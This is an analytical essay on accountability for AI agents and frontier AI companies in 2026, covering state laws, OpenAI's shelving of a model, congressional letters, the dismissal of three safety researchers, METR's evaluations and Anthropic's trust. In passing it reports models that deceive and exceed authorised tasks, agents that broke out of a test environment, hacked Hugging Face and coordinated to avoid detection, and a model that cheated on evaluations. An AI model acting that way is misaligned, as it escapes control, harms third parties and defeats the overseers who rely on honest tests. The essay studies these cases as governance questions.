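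Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, hold that responsibility must rest with people. Their argument is about deterrence and does not depend on whether AI is conscious. Officials follow rules partly because they care about their jobs, income and liberty, and they cannot switch those concerns off. A developer can build an AI system that responds to penalties, but the developer, an operator or an attacker can just as easily remove that response or erase the system's memory of the penalty. Deleting a faulty system may protect the public, but Schmitz and Bryson do not think it holds the system responsible.

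Schmitz and Bryson worry most that the people who bought, built or deployed an AI system may escape blame if everyone treats the system as responsible. They call an arrangement that allows this an "ethics sink". They want clear human lines of accountability for every decision that involves AI, and staff who can verify that the system works. Staff can do this without understanding the model's internals. For example, if software marks the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read the documents and check.

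They also defend something close to professional accountability. Officials have different moral outlooks, which helps explain why some question instructions or report wrongdoing. A government that replaced many officials with one AI system could lose this safeguard even if the system followed every rule.

One reply to Schmitz and Bryson is that courts fine companies even though companies do not fear punishment either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) makes a similar argument from maritime law, which treats a ship as a legal person so that people it has harmed can sue it when its owner is out of reach. The paper argues that it is reasonable to require some AI agents to register as legal persons for the same purpose. This works without the ship fearing anything, because its owner does not want to lose it. An AI agent is harder to sanction effectively, though, because it could then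 copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted company may abandon it and start another.

Dubnick later paired four settings with four forms of accountability, which makes the disagreement easier to see. The supply robot achieves answerability, the organisational form, when it explains its route. An agent could also achieve responsiveness, the political form, by adjusting to the needs of the people it serves. Liability, the legal form, requires someone with something to lose, which for now means the people or companies behind the agent. Responsibility, the professional form, is the hardest for an agent to meet because someone else can rewrite its standards overnight. A manager defers to an engineer because the engineer's standards are stable and the engineer's own.

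*Designing for Accountable Agents* reports that Dubnick also matched each setting with an inner motive: obedience in organisations, obligation in law, fidelity in the professions and amenability in politics. Developers can train an agent to act as if it had these motives. This would be useful, but it does not answer Schmitz and Bryson's argument, because whoever controls the training can also remove that behaviour.

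It therefore seems right to expect agents to give accounts and to leave the consequences with people, but this is fair only if those people had real control. The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they could not control. Schmitz and Bryson insist that anyone who bears responsibility must have discretion as well as something to lose. In the earthquake example, the operator meets that test for the postponed maintenance because they ordered it. The late delivery is more the fault of whoever wrote the one-day rule. Since the robots came from several countries, that person may work for an organisation over which the operator has no authority.

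## Classifying the accountability of AI companies

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, face all four types of accountability. The laws, letters and news reports about them don't use Romzek and Dubnick's terms, so the classification here is original and in places debatable. The table gives one example of each type from 2026.

| Type | Example | Source of control | Degree of control | Possible consequence |
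|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | State laws on frontier AI | Outside: legislatures and state enforcers | High for reporting, lower for safety decisions | Fines |
| Hierarchical | OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Inside: senior managers | High | A cancelled release, or discipline for staff |
| Political | Letters to OpenAI from members of Congress | Outside: elected representatives | Low | Bad publicity, hearings or a new law |
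| Professional | Reliance on safety researchers' judgement | Inside: expert staff | Low | Loss of standing among peers |

### Laws, managers and legislators

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report an incident and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm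 Morrison Foerster.

These laws are a form of legal accountability because outsiders make binding rules and can punish a company for breaking them. The degree of control is less clear, because the states set the reporting deadlines but the companies write their own safety frameworks. SB 53 lets California penalise a large developer for breaking its framework, but what the framework requires can be disputed. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office (2026), 29 members of the House of Representatives wrote that OpenAI had rated a model high-risk for cybersecurity and released it in February 2026 without some safeguards that its framework prescribed. OpenAI's reason was that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above New York's revenue threshold.

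OpenAI's managers exercised tighter control over GPT-6.1 Astra, a model they had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that they had shelved it. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

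Shelving the release was hierarchical accountability because managers applied a company standard. But Jain is both a superior and a specialist, whereas the typology's manager is a layperson who either gives orders or defers to experts. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. If OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, simply accepted the safety staff's judgement, the decision was also partly professional accountability. It is a hopeful contrast to Thiokol, where managers overruled engineers in order to launch, but it is only one decision, made under standards that the company can change.

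The letters from Congress are political accountability. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The 29 House members asked 23 questions about the incident and wanted answers by 24 August. Senator Richard Blumenthal sent seven more questions in September. Blumenthal (2026) asked whether OpenAI had restricted an outside investigation. He set a deadline of 24 September but named no penalty for missing it. A letter like this can embarrass a company or lead to hearings, but it cannot direct the company's testing. Public campaigns are political accountability for the same reason. Blumenthal also promoted a bill that would make independent audits mandatory, which would turn his request into a legal demand if Congress passed it.

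### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI had brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been the technical contact for METR. Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three safety researchers for a "breach of trust" after finding that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. OpenAI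 did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak gave a different account. He said that OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason was how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking information to the press about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. They said that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that OpenAI was developing its internal policies "in real time". Balesni had worked with people outside the company on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared.

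Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, but it had not done so. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and, according to the letter, reported this to the executive within minutes.

The dispute can be read as a conflict between hierarchical and professional accountability. OpenAI enforced its rules on information through dismissal, the strongest sanction an employer has. The researchers appealed to their field's norm that people who work on safety should be able to speak openly with outside experts. On this reading, a superior's demand for confidentiality prevailed over the researchers' judgement about what a proper investigation needed.

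Much of the researchers' defence doesn't fit that reading, however. Korbak said he was doing the job OpenAI had given him, and Balesni said senior people supported his work, so both were claiming to have obeyed the hierarchy. If they are right, the conflict may have been between what managers encouraged earlier and what they punished later. Romzek and Ingraham found a similar reversal in the US Air Force. Wang's explanation concerns an email account and hardly involves professional standards.

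A firm classification would require knowing which policies were in force, what information each researcher shared, and whether a manager approved it. Neither side has published enough to establish this. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the researchers say the rules were still changing. Both could be partly right, since a general confidentiality policy can be clear while the rules for an unprecedented investigation are not. If Korbak gave METR material he knew he had to withhold, his dismissal was ordinary discipline, and many professions would also condemn the disclosure. If OpenAI dismissed him for the candour that the investigation required, hierarchical accountability displaced professional accountability. OpenAI's silence doesn't show which happened, because employers often keep personnel decisions confidential.

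The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end the work. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. There is more evidence for their fear that OpenAI would restrict auditors' access.

### An expert evaluator without authority

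METR is outside OpenAI and cannot give it orders. Under the grid, loose control from outside counts as political accountability, but METR has no constituents. Its influence comes from expertise, which the grid places inside the organisation. The Dutch Data Protection Authority was hard to place for much the same reason, although, unlike METR, it had an official role.

In an early statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under nondisclosure agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had no formal role in release decisions. Some of these limits remained in later work. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about OpenAI's tests of whether a malicious user could retrain its gpt-oss-120b model to do dangerous things, and had to submit its post to OpenAI for approval. METR (2026) evaluated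 another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on similar terms.

These agreements gave METR a contractual duty to OpenAI. In the typology's terms, METR was therefore legally accountable to the company it was evaluating, while OpenAI had no matching duty to follow METR's advice. OpenAI nevertheless approved a summary reporting that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software. METR has some financial independence because it runs on donations, though AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

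For the Hugging Face investigation, two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR stated in its report, excerpted in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Blumenthal cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and supplied data on only one week of the agents' activity. Both statements can be true, because METR's statement about redactions does not cover evidence that the investigators never saw.

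The November pilot gives METR more freedom, but within limits that OpenAI has agreed to. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR will set its own priorities while it examines one large training run. Apollo Research has to accept redactions of confidential information, but not redactions made merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from employees, Apollo can say so. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

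It seems best to classify METR's work as external professional review, which has no cell in Romzek and Dubnick's grid. Illinois's audit requirement could change that classification even if the tests stay the same. From 2028, the law will require large developers to undergo audits, so the auditor will be an instrument of legal accountability, much as an inspector general can be.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

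Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that elects a majority of its board. The trustees may not directly hold company stock, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Fortune, 2026). Through a company, the seven co-founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else.

The trustees own no stock, which suggests an external source of control, but their power comes from Anthropic's own governance structure. That power has no end date, though it can be amended, so the trust's independence depends partly on who can amend it and how easily.

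The degree of control is also difficult to judge. The trust's control is low if measured by how often it intervenes, because electing directors is not the same as running the company. But whoever chooses most of the board can decisively influence who leads the company. The grid has no good way to record a power that is important but rarely used.

The arrangement is easier to classify as two relationships. The board's control over Anthropic's executives is hierarchical. The trust's relationship with the directors it elects is closest to political accountability, since the directors resemble representatives and the trust resembles their electorate. The resemblance is limited because the public, whose long-term benefit the trust is supposed to protect, does not vote for the trustees.

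### Investors, customers and rivals

Romzek and Dubnick designed the typology for public agencies, which get most of their money from legislatures and whose clients often have nowhere else to go. An AI company's customers can complain, which fits political accountability, but they can also switch to a rival without complaining. Investors are harder to classify as a group. An investor with a contract can hold the company legally accountable, while a prospective investor can only threaten to put the money elsewhere.

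That threat can be powerful. OpenAI's nonprofit board briefly dismissed Altman in November 2023. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* reports that investors then objected to the nonprofit's control of the company, and that OpenAI planned to end that control. Investors had no authority to order this. Their influence had limits, since the attorneys general of California and Delaware could still block a later version of the plan.

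Competition adds to the pressure. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier developers describe "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country. The signatories wanted industry and governments to be able to gain time to deal with risks. Rivals affect how much OpenAI's managers will give up for safety, but it would be odd to call OpenAI accountable to them, because they don't expect it to explain itself to them.

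Rivalry can also make a company more open. On 12 September 2026, three days after Blumenthal's letter, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access to OpenAI's systems. The timing makes the promise look like a response to political accountability, but Mowshowitz describes it as a response to a similar pledge by Anthropic. The timing alone cannot show which mattered more, and a researcher who considers only the four types could easily miss Anthropic's influence.

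A fifth type, market accountability, would therefore be useful for classifying accountability to investors and customers, who have expectations of the company and can withdraw their money. It would fit Romzek and Dubnick's broad definition better than Bovens's, because a customer can leave without asking for an explanation. Competition is better treated as a condition that makes investors' and customers' threats to withdraw their money more credible.

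### Whether the lesson from *Challenger* applies

The displacement that Romzek and Dubnick described at NASA can happen at an AI company only if the company has professional standards to displace.

AI development has few settled standards. OpenAI told NPR that none yet exist for embedded evaluations. In December, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explained where each of the company's methods falls short. Even a routine measurement can depend on a disputed choice. METR's estimate of how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat. A safety researcher who approves a model has no equivalent of the agreed methods an engineer uses to calculate the load on a bridge.

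Some norms are emerging. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, who had helped write a position paper with researchers from across the industry on monitoring models' written reasoning, argued in their letter that companies should not make models harder to monitor while safety depends on monitoring. A company under commercial pressure could set aside a norm like this before it became a settled standard. The loss would then be harder to detect than at NASA, because managers could say that experts had never agreed on the rule.

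NASA's engineers had no settled test for the booster joint, but they had a rule about the burden of proof. AI companies could adopt a similar rule without waiting for better measurements. OpenAI has a programme, which Wang had co-led, for "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A safety case puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed, but it doesn't protect anyone if managers can approve a weak one.

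Recent comparisons between AI and *Challenger* mostly use explanations other than Romzek and Dubnick's. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) uses Vaughan's normalization of deviance and safety science, which traces accidents to interactions among people, incentives and equipment. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* also takes its main idea from Vaughan, while *Reframing AI Loss of Control* bases its theory on cybernetics, management control and control theory.

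Kroll and colleagues argue that information technology companies already commonly work under the conditions for disaster, including constant rush, weak internal controls and cultures that discourage people from reporting bad news. They describe how business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of its 737 MAX 8 airliner. Boeing argued that the subsystem had worked in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways that the company did not explain to pilots.

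They also give a reason to doubt that more professional accountability would be enough. In their view, AI safety researchers concentrate too much on technical fixes, such as better training and benchmarks, and neglect the organisations that use them. If so, deferring to those researchers could repeat that neglect, much as Vaughan thought NASA's engineering culture contributed to the agency's failure. Kroll and colleagues recommend senior roles for safety staff, which would strengthen their place in the hierarchy, and rewards for persistent critics, which would protect professional dissent.

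Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that risk "from AI" is a separate kind of disaster. The Hugging Face incident supports them in part, since OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails for the tests and took days to notice the attack. But Blumenthal's letter, which cites METR's investigation, also describes agents that coordinated to avoid detection. Such behavior could make failures harder to find than the O-ring damage that NASA's engineers could measure after recovering a booster.
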